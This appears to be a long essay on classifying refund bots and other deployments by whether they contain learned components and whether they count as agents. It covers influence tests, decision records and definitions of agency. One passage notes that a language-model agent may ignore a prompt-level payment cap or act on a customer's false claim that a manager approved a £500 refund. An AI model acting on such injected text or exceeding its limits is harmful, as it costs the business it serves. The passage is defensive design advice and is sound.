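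Safety Nets are hard to classify with the test. If engineers retrained the network and rebuilt the list of corrections, the advice in the listed situations would stay the same, so in one sense training has no effect on that advice. But the network is still learned, and its output can affect the advice between the listed situations. The team should record the network as learned and note where the corrections override it.

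Katz and colleagues report that standards bodies have published a standard for ACAS Xa, the airliner version, which uses the table, and that the US Federal Aviation Administration has issued an order with instructions for manufacturers on how to implement it. But the researchers expect systems that use neural networks to need new certification processes.

### Rules that came from data

Similar conversions happen in office software. Suppose an analyst fits a regression to past refund claims and rounds the coefficients to make a scorecard. A claim gets 3 points if it has no photograph, 2 if it concerns the customer's first order and 1 if it arrives more than 20 days after delivery. A clerk types the points into bot A's rules table, along with an instruction to send any claim with 4 or more points to a person.

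The card's points are learned because they came from a regression, even though they look like something a committee agreed on. Typing the numbers in doesn't change where they came from, and rounding them only makes the fit less precise. If staff later replace all the points with their own figures, the points are no longer learned, but the regression may still be the reason the card asks about photographs and not, say, the customer's postcode.

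The origin of a decision tree can be even harder to see. A vendor might have a neural network that scores claims for fraud, but customers who want rules they can read. The vendor runs the network on 100,000 invented claims, records its answers, fits a decision tree to them and deletes the network. The shop receives a list of ordinary-looking rules, such as "if the claim is over £40 and the account is less than 12 days old, pass it to a person". Training shaped these rules twice, when the vendor fitted the network and when it fitted the tree.

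The tree won't be a perfect copy of the network either. Julian and colleagues tried decision trees on the ACAS Xu table before settling on networks, and trees of up to 100 MB gave different advice from the table in more than 6% of situations.

A neural network converted exactly into ordinary code would still be a learned component. The decision diagrams by Boniol and colleagues amount to about 1.5 million lines of C code with no weights. If they had built the diagrams from the networks' answers instead of the tables, the code would have looked much the same, but it would have contained everything the networks had learned, including the mistakes.

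Recorded office scripts usually aren't learned. A clerk switches on a recorder, copies an order number from an email into the refund system, clicks "approve" and switches the recorder off. The tool then repeats those steps for each new email. The recording is data in a loose sense, but the tool doesn't choose anything by comparing alternatives. The clerk specified each step by doing it, much as she could have by writing it down.

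The answer changes if the tool generalises. Suppose it records 50 clerks and infers that they usually click "escalate" when the claim is over £70. Nobody specified the £70 threshold, so the tool must have fitted it to the recordings. The recorder might also use a trained image model to find the "approve" button when the screen layout changes. In that case, the part that finds the button is learned, even though the sequence of steps is written.

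### Programs that work out their own answers

People sometimes assume that a program must have learned something if it does things that nobody listed. Expert systems are a good counterexample. Suppose staff write three rules for lost parcels:

- If the courier's record shows a delivery and the customer says nothing came, the delivery is in dispute.
- If a delivery is in dispute and there is no signature, the courier is liable.
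- If the courier is liable, refund the customer and bill the courier.

A program that handles parcel claims is not learned if people wrote all of its rules and processing claims doesn't change them. Such a program can still combine rules. For example, when a customer reports a missing parcel, it can find a delivery record without a signature and bill the courier, even though no single rule connects the customer's message to the bill. With 500 rules, it may well reach conclusions that surprise the people who wrote the rules.

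Planners, such as route-finding software, also produce actions that nobody listed. Whether or not a planner counts as an agent, the team only has to look at what goes into the search to decide whether anything is learned. Travel times estimated from last year's journeys are learned, while the speed limit on each road is not. Some planners also use a trained model to decide which options to try first, and that model needs its own entry in the list.

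Fitted values are distinct from ordinary inputs. A planner acts differently when it reads "road closed" from a live feed, just as bot A does when the courier updates an order. The data changes the situation, but not how the program responds to a given situation.

A legal classification can't replace this test, because the legal answer can be the opposite of the technical one. The non-binding *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (European Commission, 2025) count expert systems among AI techniques and exclude some simple statistical predictors.

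### Code that no person wrote

In program search, software generates many versions of a piece of code, often using a language model, then scores each one and keeps the best. If the scores come from past claims, this is the same calculation as the £30, £50 and £80 one, but it compares whole programs instead of limits. The chosen program is learned even if it is only ten lines long and any programmer could follow it.

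Suppose instead that the search is only for a faster program, and must prove that a candidate gives the same outputs as a human-written specification before accepting it. The search then affects how quickly the bot answers but not what it does, so the mapping from claims to actions is still written rather than learned.

The hardest case is ordinary code that a language model wrote once and now runs unchanged. Running a model on every transaction costs money and its output can vary, so companies have good reason to want fixed code instead. *Compiled AI* (2026) describes workflows in which a language model runs once to generate code, which then controls every transaction. Each piece of code has to pass security, syntax, execution and accuracy checks before deployment.

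A system described as "compiled" can still run a model. The definition in *Compiled AI* permits calls to a language model inside individual tools if their format is fixed in advance. In *Blueprint First, Model Second* (2025) and *LLM-as-Code* (2026), code controls the order of the steps, but a language model still carries out some of them. Any system that makes these calls has a learned component while it runs. Code that makes no such calls is harder to classify.

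Suppose an engineer tells a model to write a bot that pays small refund claims automatically and sends the rest to a person. The model writes bot A's code, with a limit of £50. The engineer checks that it works and deploys it.

There is a decent argument that this bot isn't learned. It has no weights that anyone could retrain, an engineer can read every line, and it will treat the same claim the same way next year. Programmers also routinely use compilers, which turn programs into machine instructions that no person wrote, and nobody calls the result learned. And if the engineer noticed the £50, thought about it and kept it, she arguably chose it herself, just as she would have if a colleague had suggested it.

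The opposing argument concerns where the £50 limit came from. A compiler is supposed to preserve what the programmer specified, but this model had to supply a number for "small". It wrote 50 because of its training, and a model with different training might have written 40. If the engineer only checked that the code ran, no person ever chose the limit. Bot B's figure at least came from the shop's own refund claims, while this model may have had no access to them.

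I think the second argument is right about the £50, and the first is right about anything the engineer specified. If she had asked for a limit of £50 and a 30-day window, the model would only have been translating her rule into code, and an error would be an ordinary bug. So the team should compare the code with the instructions and list the values and conditions that the model supplied. If a person considers one of these and decides to keep it, it becomes a written rule. The others should stay marked as the model's choices.

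Whether the code counts as learned also depends on how the developers chose it. If the model writes one program and it passes an accuracy check, the check is a normal software test. But if the model writes 20 programs and the developers keep the one that does best on 1,000 past claims, they have fitted the program to those claims. Fitting could also happen more gradually, if the model keeps revising one program until its score is high enough.

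*Progressive Crystallization* (2026) describes a method that is closer to learning. A language model agent first does the work while its developers record what it does. They then extract a fixed workflow from those records, using ideas from process mining, which reconstructs a business process from event logs. In the final stage the workflow is deterministic and calls no language model. By this test it is still learned, because its steps came from data about how a trained model behaved, much as the fraud rules came from the deleted network.

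Writing only "learned" or "not learned" would leave out whether a model runs when a claim comes in and who or what chose the rules, which are the two facts that matter most about such code. For the engineer's refund bot, the component list could say "Language model wrote the code; no model runs; model chose the £50 limit; nobody has reviewed it."

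## Deployments that mix written rules with a learned part

Once the team has an answer for each part, it can classify the whole deployment. A deployment has no learned component only if every path from an input to an action is free of learned parts. A single path with a learned part makes the deployment mixed, even if the bot uses that path for one claim in a thousand.

A team can apply this rule by adapting taint tracing, a security technique that IMDA suggests for complex agent systems. Security engineers use it to map every workflow and follow untrusted data to see where it can end up, and the team can follow learned outputs in the same way. An engineer first marks each learned part on the component list. She then marks every part that reads a marked part's output, or that runs only when that output allows it, and repeats this step until nothing new gets a mark. If any action is marked,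 the deployment is mixed.

In bot C, the marks spread from the damage classifier to the 0.8 rule and from there to the payment. A trained model that forecasts next month's refund total for the finance director also gets a mark, but that mark doesn't spread because no part of the bot reads the forecast. If the director reads the forecast and lowers the £50 limit, the limit is still a written rule.

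Whether a deployment counts as mixed depends on where the team says the path ends. Bot A sends refund instructions to the payment company, which may use a trained fraud check to block some refunds. Bot A has no learned component if its action is sending the instruction, but it is part of a mixed deployment if the action is the money reaching the customer. The team should write down which boundary it used. The wider boundary is usually better for handling complaints, because a missing refund matters to the customer regardless of whose software blocked it.

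If a part lies on a path and the team doesn't know where that part came from, the team can't conclude that the deployment has no learned component. It can only write "none found" and name the part.

### How much the learned part matters

"Mixed" covers both a script with one fitted average and a bot that lets a language model choose every step. These shouldn't face the same requirements, so the team also has to ask how much the learned part matters. It should keep that question separate from whether the bot has a learned part at all. A classifier that rarely changes what the bot does may justify lighter testing, but the bot still isn't rule-based, and a record that says it is will mislead anyone investigating a case where the classifier did change the outcome.

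One way to measure influence is a removal test. The engineer replaces the learned part with something written, runs past claims through both versions and counts the differences:

D = Σᵢ cᵢ · 1[a(xᵢ) ≠ a₀(xᵢ)]

Here a(xᵢ) is what the bot did with claim i, and a₀(xᵢ) is what it would do after the replacement. The bracketed term is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The weight cᵢ measures how much that difference matters, and setting every weight to 1 gives a plain count of the differences.

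Suppose bot C receives 10,000 claims a month. Of these, 8,800 never reach the photograph classifier because they are too old, too large or about something other than damage. Of the other 1,200, the bot pays the 900 that score above 0.8 and passes 300 to a person. If the engineer removes the image company's classifier and the old fallback, and has the bot send all 1,200 to a person, 900 outcomes change. That is 9% of all claims but 75% of those that reach the classifier. The first figure is useful for planning staff time, but the second is a better guide to how much the shop relies on the classifier when it uses it.

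The count depends heavily on the choice of replacement. If the bot paid all 1,200 claims instead, only 300 outcomes would change. The count also depends on what counts as an outcome. If staff would approve 870 of the 900 claims they now have to review, only 30 customers would get a different answer, and the other 870 would get the same answer later.

A plain count can also miss rare but costly cases. Suppose the image model can flag burnt batteries, and a written rule sends those claims to the product safety team. If such a photograph arrives once in 30,000 claims, about 72% of months contain none, so a test on one month's claims would probably show that the flag changes nothing. But if the shop puts the expected cost of missing one at £20,000, the flag is worth about £6,700 a month, which is more than the £3,600 cost of the 900 extra manual reviews at £4 each. The engineer should add rare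 cases to the test by hand and give them realistic costs.

Removing parts one at a time is misleading when one part can replace another. If she removes only the image company's classifier, the old classifier takes over, and perhaps 60 outcomes change because the two disagree. If she removes only the old classifier, about one claim a month changes. Each part looks minor when tested alone, but together they account for 900 automatic payments. It is better to remove all the learned parts together before testing them separately.

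Past claims also can't show how people would react if the shop paid every small damage claim without looking at the photograph. Fraud would probably rise, and last month's data contains none of those new claims. The test is of very little use for bot D, because removing the language model leaves no bot to compare. The tools the model can call are a better guide to how much damage D could do.

### When a person approves the result

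US federal guidance classifies AI by its influence on decisions. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025, memorandum M-25-21) sets minimum risk practices for "high-impact" AI in federal agencies. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on, for example, someone's rights, safety or access to services. A model can contribute to such a decision without being a principal basis for it.

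The US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) applies this test to recruitment in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026). It calls the test "functional, not formal", meaning that an agency should look at what justifies the decision in practice. If software summarises an applicant's documents and an official then reads the documents and decides from them, OPM generally wouldn't treat the summary as a principal basis for the decision. If officials in practice approve whatever the software produces, its output is a principal basis, even though a person signed off every case. These are OPM's views and not official OMB determinations, and the memo's stated aim is to get agencies to use more AI in hiring.

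The removal test can miss a classifier's influence on human decisions. Bot C passes 300 damage claims to a clerk with or without the classifier, so the test counts no change for them. But suppose the clerk sees "damage score: 0.41" beside each photograph and refuses the low-scoring claims without looking. The classifier effectively determines those refusals.

IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or modify an agent's actions and how quickly they respond. A clerk who agrees with 297 of 300 scores and spends four seconds on each is probably not reviewing them carefully. A high agreement rate alone doesn't show this, because clerks should usually agree with an accurate classifier. Hiding the score on a random sample of claims would give stronger evidence. If clerks approve 60% of the claims without a score and 20% of similar claims with one, the score is clearly affecting their decisions.

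OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), a companion memorandum about buying AI, restates M-25-21's definition but says "the primary basis" instead of "a principal basis". The difference matters for Bot C, which pays only if a claim is recent, small and high-scoring. The score is plausibly *a* principal basis for that payment, but it is much harder to argue that it is *the* primary one. "A principal basis" is presumably the wording to follow, since the purchasing memorandum says it is using M-25-21's definition.

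### Learned readers and learned scores

In many office systems, a learned part reads a document and written rules do the rest. Suppose the shop starts accepting scanned receipts, and a trained text-recognition program extracts the date and amount for bot A's rules. If the program reads £80 as £30, bot A pays a claim that should have gone to a person. The log looks correct because it shows an amount of £30, a limit of £50 and a payment.

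Small error rates also add up across fields. If the program reads five fields from each receipt and gets each one right 99% of the time, independently, it reads all five correctly on about 95% of receipts. Out of 10,000 claims, about 490 would have at least one wrong field. A written check against the price in the order database would catch many of the wrong amounts. When an official relies on extracted information, OPM wants the output to identify the document behind each determination, and wants the official to be able to access that document. This would also help refund staff, who could open the receipt.

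Bot C uses the other common arrangement, in which a learned score feeds a fixed cut-off. The 0.8 cut-off is a written rule, but its effect depends on the model that produces the scores. Suppose the image company updates its model, and 150 photographs a month that would have scored 0.82 now score 0.79. Automatic payments fall from 900 to 750 a month, although nobody changed the shop's code. The shop also can't assume that a score of 0.8 means an 80% chance of damage unless someone has checked the scores against known outcomes.

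To detect such a shift, the shop can keep a set of photographs with known answers and score them again every week. OMB requires something similar for federal contracts: agencies must run independent evaluations on data they have defined themselves. That data should resemble the data in actual use and be withheld from the vendor, who could otherwise tune its model to the test.

### Fixed limits around a language model

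Bot D becomes easier to control if the payment tool refuses any amount over £50. If the shop instead tells the language model never to pay more than £50, the model may not comply, because the instruction is only another input to the learned part. For this reason, IMDA recommends system-level deterministic limits, especially for higher-risk actions.

Terminal 3, a data privacy firm, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll, according to a case study collected by IMDA. Before each run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that specifies which employee records the agent can use, the limits on expense claims and the maximum total bank transfer. A protected hardware environment checks every action against the credential and blocks anything outside it. Salaries and account numbers stay inside that environment, so the agent can't leak them.

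The deployment is still mixed, because the model chooses what to do within the limits. A cap limits only the quantity it applies to. With a £50 cap per payment and no other limit, 200 wrong payments can cost up to £10,000. The shop also needs a cap per customer and per day.

Some limits only work if the learned part sorts the cases correctly. Dayos, an automation company in another of IMDA's case studies, sorted types of IT request into three tiers by how bad an error would be, whether staff could undo it and whether a person could realistically review it. Its agent handles the lowest tier, about 60% of requests, without an engineer. In the middle 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer approves any action. The agent doesn't handle the top 10%, which includes changes to permissions. But the agent also reads each request and judges its urgency and complexity. "Access requests"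 are in the lowest tier, so an agent that mistook a permission change for an access request could apply the wrong limits, unless the permission system separately refused the change. Dayos has a reviewer audit a sample of the lowest tier every two weeks, which should reveal such mistakes after the fact.

### Ordinary tools that a language model calls

Bot D's payment tool takes an order number and an amount and sends the money. People wrote all of it, and bot A could use the same tool unchanged. D's action can be written as

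a = T(M_θ(x))

where x is the customer's message, M_θ is the language model with its weights θ, and T is the tool. T contains no fitted values. But the weights affect which order number and amount T receives and whether it runs at all, so the action depends on them. The tool alone therefore contains nothing learned, while the agent with the tool does. The same is true when a language model calls a calculator, a database or a route planner. On the component list, the tool's origin stays "written", and the team adds the language model as one of its callers.

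A tool that was safe for clerks may not be safe for an agent, because its designers could rely on the clerks for some of the protection. For example, a shop's refund tool might have no rate limit because no clerk could type fast enough to need one. A clerk who misunderstands the refund policy and makes 20 wrong payments of £40 in an hour costs the shop £800, while an agent that makes the same mistake once a second costs it £144,000 in an hour.

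Clerks also notice when something odd happens. If the screen freezes after a clerk clicks "pay", she will probably check the account before she clicks again. An agent may treat the timeout as a failure and repeat the call, so the tool should reject a second payment for the same claim. If someone writes that a manager has already approved a £500 refund, a clerk can ring the manager, but a language model may simply act on the message. Approvals should therefore come from a system that customers can't write to, and an "Are you sure?" box doesn't help if the agent can click "yes" itself.

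Permissions need the same review. A clerk's login may open every customer's account because her work varies, but the agent needs access only to the order it is processing. IMDA's sample controls include giving each agent only the tools it needs and requiring strict input formats. IMDA also lists rate limits as an option.

Approval of a tool shouldn't extend to everything the tool can do. In Tencent's coding assistant CodeBuddy, a developer can approve a command pattern for fetching documentation. If a later command fits the pattern but has a second instruction attached, CodeBuddy can ask for approval again. A refund tool with a free-text "notes" field could need a similar check if another program acts on those notes.

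### What reopens the decision

A classification describes the system on the day the team examined it. The team can use the definition of a "significant modification" in M-25-21 to decide whether a later change is large enough to need another look. OMB defines it as an update to an AI application, or to the conditions or context of its use, that meaningfully alters the AI's impact, "rendering prior evaluations, training, or documentation misleading". A change can therefore be significant even if nobody touches the code. For example, if the shop starts selling furniture and bot C's classifier has only handled crockery, the old test results are misleading.

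The definition covers only changes to existing AI applications, so it does not apply when a vendor adds a trained model to bot A, which was not an AI application before. The team should check every deployment, including those it classified as written rules only, to see whether the old record is now misleading.

| Change | Effect on the classification | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| A supplier adds a trained sorting model to the help-desk queue behind bot A | Written rules only becomes mixed | Trace the queue's effect on claims; ask the supplier about the model |
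| An analyst replaces A's £50 limit with one calculated from past claims | Written rules only becomes mixed | Record the data; rerun claims between the old and new limits |
| The analyst refits B's £63 limit and gets £58 | No change | Rerun claims between £58 and £63; check who loses |
| The vendor replaces C's old damage classifier with a rule that sends claims to a person | Still mixed, because the image company's classifier remains | Block the connection again; repeat the removal test |
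| A language-model agent gains access to A's payment tool | A is unchanged, but the new agent with the tool is mixed | Review the tool's limits and permissions before switching on access |

IMDA groups the triggers for a review into technical changes, changes in the environment, performance problems and new regulatory requirements. It also grades the review by risk. Prompt refinements may get a lighter review, model updates and changes in autonomy may need a full one, and changes that affect high-stakes decisions may call for an immediate new risk assessment. The grading is sensible, but some prompt refinements may need more than a lighter review. Adding "be generous with upset customers" to bot D's prompt is a one-line refinement that could change hundreds of refunds. The engineer could check by running the old and new prompts on the same 1,000 past claims, several times each to separate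 the effect of the prompt from random variation.

Many of these changes happen at a supplier, so the team may not hear about them. OMB tells agencies to consider requiring vendors to notify them before adding AI features or components to a system under contract. The shop can make that notice a firm contract term. OMB also encourages contracts that require a new version to meet performance standards before release, or require the vendor to return to the old version if the new one fails them. A technical barrier helps when a notice doesn't arrive. According to IMDA, the pharmaceutical company MSD by default confines agents that come with a vendor's software to that vendor's own platform. The release of a new feature then doesn't by itself give the feature access to MSD's other systems.

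### The decision record

The record should fit on one page, with the component list attached, so that people read it. One person should be responsible for it, because otherwise a supplier's notice about a new model may reach someone who doesn't know it matters. The record should also list the functions that the stricter requirements apply to. M-25-21 applies to the functions that use or rely on AI, not to the whole information system around them.

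For bot C, with invented dates and the figures above, it might look like this.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Deployment and boundary | Bot C, version 4.2, from the claim form to the customer receiving money or an answer |
| Owner | Head of refunds |
| Classification | Mixed |
| Known learned parts | Image company's damage classifier; vendor's old damage classifier |
| Evidence | Code trace and file search, 3 November 2026; blocked-connection test, 5 November; written answers from the vendor and image company |
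| Influence | In October, 1,200 of 10,000 claims reached the classifier; sending them all to staff instead would change 900 outcomes |
| What that figure misses | Burnt batteries; the effect of visible scores on staff; changes in customers' behaviour |
| Written limits | £50 per claim and 30 days; no limit on claims per customer |
| Unknown | How the help-desk program sorts claims; training data for the old classifier |
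| Withheld | Image company's training data and current version; payment company's fraud method |
| Decision | Apply the requirements for learned components to the damage check, its fallback and the staff screen that shows the score; test the rest as ordinary software |
| Reopen if | A supplier adds or updates a model; anyone changes the 0.8 cut-off or the fallback; another agent gains access to the payment tool; the weekly photograph test shifts |
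| Next review | 3 May 2027, or sooner if one of those things happens |

A record for bot A would be shorter, but its evidence would need to be at least as good. If the team wrongly decides that A has no learned component, nobody will be looking for one, whereas someone testing C's classifier may still notice that the team was wrong to call it unimportant. Similarly, when an agency decides that a use of AI in a presumed high-impact category isn't high-impact, OMB requires an official to put that in writing and generally requires the agency to publish a summary with its reasons.

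## Deciding whether a system without learning is an agent

The team now knows whether its deployment contains anything learned, but it still has to decide separately whether the deployment is an agent. Bot C's damage classifier is learned, but few people would call it an agent, because on its own it only turns a photograph into a number. NASA's Remote Agent is the opposite case. It controlled a spacecraft for more than a day in 1999 by searching for plans and reasoning from hand-written models of the equipment.

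### What four definitions require

One of the seven definitions that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel collect, by Masterman and colleagues (2024), requires a language model, so no system without learning can meet it. Four others leave the question open:

- Russell and Norvig (1995) count anything that people can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors.
- Franklin and Graesser (1997) want a system that keeps sensing and acting on its environment to serve its own agenda, and whose actions are meant to change what it will sense later.
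- Wooldridge (1999) counts computer systems that can act autonomously in some environment to meet their design objectives.
- Shavit and colleagues (2023) describe agentic AI systems as taking actions that consistently contribute to goals over an extended period, "without their behavior having been specified in advance".

Four simple programs show where these differ: a thermostat; a script that emails yesterday's sales total to a manager at 2 a.m.; bot A, the refund bot that runs only on typed rules; and a planner that sends routes to delivery vans and searches for new ones when a van runs late.

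| | Thermostat | Nightly script | Bot A | Van planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell and Norvig | Yes | Barely: it reads a clock and a sales table | Yes | Yes |
| Franklin and Graesser | Yes, if keeping a room at 20°C is an agenda | No | Doubtful | Yes, if delivering parcels is an agenda |
| Wooldridge | Yes, if it contains a computer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Shavit and colleagues | No | No | No | Probably |

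Wooldridge's definition excludes very little, since nearly any program that runs unattended acts to meet its design objectives. Franklin and Graesser's is narrower because the system's actions have to affect what it senses later. A thermostat passes easily because turning on the heating warms the room it measures. The nightly script fails because its email doesn't change the sales figures it reads. Bot A's payment might change the order record that the bot reads when the same customer claims again, but the bot doesn't pay in order to change that record. The words "own agenda" are also awkward, because if they ruled out every goal that a person supplied, they would rule out bot D, whose goal is in a prompt that staff wrote.

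The definition from Shavit and colleagues comes closest to excluding written rules, because it requires that a system's behaviour not be specified in advance. Bot A fails because staff specified everything it does. The van planner qualifies if the requirement means that nobody wrote down the actions themselves, which is the more natural reading. People did write its map, goal and search procedure, which together with the day's orders determine every route. But the weights of a trained network with sampling switched off determine its output just as completely, and Shavit and colleagues presumably didn't mean to exclude such a network. Bot B fails even though its £63 limit is learned, because the finished code specifies what to do with every claim. So even this definition doesn't sort systems by whether they contain learning.

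The team should therefore say which definition it used. For bot A, "agent under Wooldridge, not under Shavit and colleagues" is more useful than a yes or no.

### Measuring agency by degree

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel replace the yes-or-no question with four scales. *Autonomy* is how far a system acts without direction from its principal, the person or people it works for. *Efficacy* is how much it can perceive and change its environment. *Goal complexity* is how many steps, subgoals and trade-offs its goals involve, and *generality* is the range of tasks it can do.

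| Level | Autonomy (A) | Efficacy (E) | Goal complexity (GC) | Generality (G) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Acts only as the principal dictates | Only observes | No goal, so not an agent | No task |
| 1 | One automated task; direct oversight of the rest | Minor impact in a simulation | One goal, pursued directly | One task |
| 2 | Several automated tasks; a person stands ready to take over | Minor impact through people, or intermediate in a simulation | One goal, with a more complex sequence of actions | Closely related tasks |
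| 3 | Most tasks; a person supplies critical decisions | Minor physical impact, intermediate through people, or comprehensive in a simulation | A goal broken into subgoals | Several different kinds of task |
| 4 | All tasks in certain circumstances; a person oversees the others | Intermediate physical impact, or comprehensive through people | Many subgoals to balance and put in order | Most human cognitive tasks |
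| 5 | All tasks without oversight | Comprehensive physical impact | Sets its own goals, without limit | All human cognitive tasks |

None of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's four scales for AI agents measures learning. The Go-playing program AlphaGo learned from professional games and from playing itself, yet they rate it only E.1 for efficacy, GC.2 for goal complexity and G.1 for generality, with A.3 for autonomy. They rate Waymo's self-driving car A.4, E.4, GC.4 and G.2.

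Kasirzadeh and Gabriel don't profile a system that runs only on written rules, and their autonomy scale doesn't clearly classify bot A. The bot performs one automated task, which suggests A.1. But it also handles every recent claim under £50 on its own and passes the others to a person, which almost exactly matches the wording of A.4. The choice matters because they suggest that periodic review may be enough for A.1 agents, while A.4 agents may need continuous monitoring and a way to override them. They probably intend A.1 for a system like bot A, since they describe agents at that level as predictable and tightly constrained. But bot A can send payments, so the team shouldn't base the review schedule on the label alone.

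On the other scales, bot A rates GC.1 and G.1. Its efficacy is harder to rate because sending money needs no human intermediary but doesn't move a physical object. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rated Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools E.3, partly because it could act through software interfaces, so E.2 or E.3 seems fair for bot A.

Bot D's efficacy is about the same if it uses the same payment tool with the same £50 cap. D differs on the other three scales because of its language model. It chooses most of its steps and hands hard cases to a person (A.3), breaks "resolve this complaint" into smaller jobs (GC.3), and handles a family of related requests (G.2). The model could also translate a poem, but its tools and instructions limit D to customer service. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out that the same model can have very different profiles depending on its tools and surroundings.

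### How the AI Agent Index chooses agents

Staufer and colleagues turned similar properties into entry requirements for the 2025 AI Agent Index. They don't offer a new definition of an agent, but a system has to pass four tests of agency:

1. It operates with at least intermediate autonomy, which is A.3 above.
2. It pursues high-level goals by planning and forming subgoals. In practice, it must reliably make at least three tool calls on its own without step-by-step instructions.
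3. It can write to a computer and choose its tools, so conversation alone isn't enough.
4. It handles under-specified instructions and adapts to new tasks.

Learning is not part of any of the four tests, yet they exclude bot A, which follows a sequence that staff set, never selects a tool and does only one job. The van planner does better on planning but fails the fourth test, because it couldn't act on an instruction like "sort out the mess in Leeds". In theory, a program could pass all four tests without any training, but language models are the obvious way to handle vague instructions. Nearly all the agents in the Index rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini models.

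A system can also be an agent and still not qualify for the Index. The Index requires either public interest, such as 10,000 online searches, or a prominent developer, such as one worth at least $1 billion. Products must also be publicly available, work without software engineering and be able to do general-purpose tasks. Bot D could pass all four tests of agency and still be left out because it handles only refunds. A product's absence from the Index is therefore very weak evidence that it isn't an agent.

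### Would it act differently if its actions had different effects?

The definitions so far describe what a system does, but not why. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) addresses the why by defining an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water, but it isn't an agent, because it wouldn't change shape for a wider pipe.

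Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up where it intended with probability p = 0.75 and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70

and if it chooses left, its chance is 0.30. Now suppose an experimenter moves the cheese so that q = 0.1. The two chances swap, and a mouse that has learned of the change over repeated trials will start going left.

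To make this precise, Kenton and colleagues give each variable V a partner, Ṽ, which sets how V depends on its causes. For the mouse's choice D, D̃ is its decision rule, and for the reward U, Ũ includes the location of the cheese. D counts as a decision if D̃ responds to a change in Ũ and stops responding once the experimenter removes all of D's effects. The second condition matters because a mouse that chooses for the sake of the cheese has no reason to keep adjusting its rule when its choice no longer affects where it goes. If its behaviour still changed with the cheese's location, something other than the consequences of its choice would be causing the change.

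A thermostat fails this test. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat keeps switching it on when the room is cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring. Kenton and colleagues therefore consider the thermostat and the process that created it to be an agent together, but not the thermostat alone. They treat most systems trained by reinforcement learning the same way. Training would produce a different policy in a different environment, but the finished policy, with its weights frozen, generally wouldn't adapt.

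Bot A is classified the same way as the thermostat. Suppose the payment company changes its interface so that the old refund instruction now charges the customer. Bot A would keep sending the instruction, but the staff would rewrite the code as soon as they found out, so the agent is the bot together with the people who maintain it. Bot D is harder to classify. Its weights are frozen too, but the language model might stop using the instruction without retraining if a notice about the change appeared in its context.

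Whether the van planner counts as an agent depends on how its map changes. If a bridge closes permanently, a planner with a fixed map keeps sending vans there until a person edits the map, so it is no more of an agent than the thermostat. A planner with a written rule that marks a road as closed after two vans turn back finds another route by itself. It adapts to the new effects of its actions, though nothing in it was fitted to data.

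The result also depends on where the team draws the system's boundary. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that what counts as a decision is relative to the variables in the model, and that choosing coarser or finer variables may affect whether their method finds an agent at all. If the team includes the staff in the system, bot A changes from a non-agent into part of an agent. This leaves the team without a single answer, but it draws attention to the people who would have to notice that the bot's actions had stopped working. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) bases its notion of functional agency on Kenton and colleagues' definition.

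Ordinary intuitions about responsibility are partly consistent with this. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked people in the UK and US about an AI system that hacked bank accounts to make money. When the user had specified both the goal and the hacking, participants rated the user's causal role at 82 out of 100 and the AI's at 62. When the user had only asked for money and the AI chose the method, they rated the user's role at 51 and the AI's at 80. Bot A resembles the first case because staff chose both its goal and its method, although participants judged a fictional AI, not a plain script.

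### Judging from behaviour alone

The causal test needs someone to change the world, or at least to work out what would happen if they did. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, ask instead which kind of explanation fits the behaviour better. A device explanation gives rules from inputs to outputs, and an agent explanation gives a goal that the system pursues more or less well. With equal starting odds, Bayes' rule gives

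P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

where M_g is the probability of the observed actions averaged over possible goals, and M_d is the same thing averaged over possible rules.

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving through a small maze with four coloured balloons. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds favoured the device explanation by more than 200 million to one. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, they favoured the agent explanation by about 940 to one. A triangle that took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would have been enough, still counted as an agent, because simple reactions explained its path even less well. A triangle that followed walls counted as a device, because the rule "turn right at a wall" explains its movement.

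The two tests give different answers for frozen networks. Orseau and colleagues argue informally that AlphaGo's policy network lends itself to being described as an agent even without any search, because "it wants to win at Go" is far shorter than a list of its weights. The network alone would not be an agent under Kenton and colleagues' reasoning, since it would play the same moves if someone changed the rules for winning. Orseau and colleagues consider the thermostat a borderline case because they find its rule and its goal about equally simple to state.

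Bot A looks like a device. Its rule fits in one sentence, while a goal such as "refund honest customers" doesn't explain why it pays three £40 claims for one £120 coat. The van planner looks more like an agent, because "deliver everything by six" is much shorter than a table of routes. Kenton and colleagues object that this approach can count accidental success as agency, as with the rock, and that it provides little evidence when a system makes a single yes-or-no choice. The second objection applies to bot A, which only pays a claim or passes it on. The causal test is the better guide when the team can read the code, as it can for bot A.

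### Remote Agent

NASA Tech Briefs (2002) describes Remote Agent as the first AI system to control a spacecraft. NASA wanted software that could keep a spacecraft working with little human supervision, especially when hardware failed, and hoped to reuse it in life support systems and chemical plants.

According to *Remote Agent Experiment Validation*, Remote Agent had three main parts. A planner took the spacecraft's current state and a set of goals and produced a schedule of high-level tasks to achieve those goals. It used backtracking search, making one choice at a time, checking it against written constraints, and undoing the most recent choice when it reached a dead end. An executive then turned the tasks into commands. The third part, for diagnosis and recovery, used a symbolic model of the equipment to infer each device's state and what had failed.

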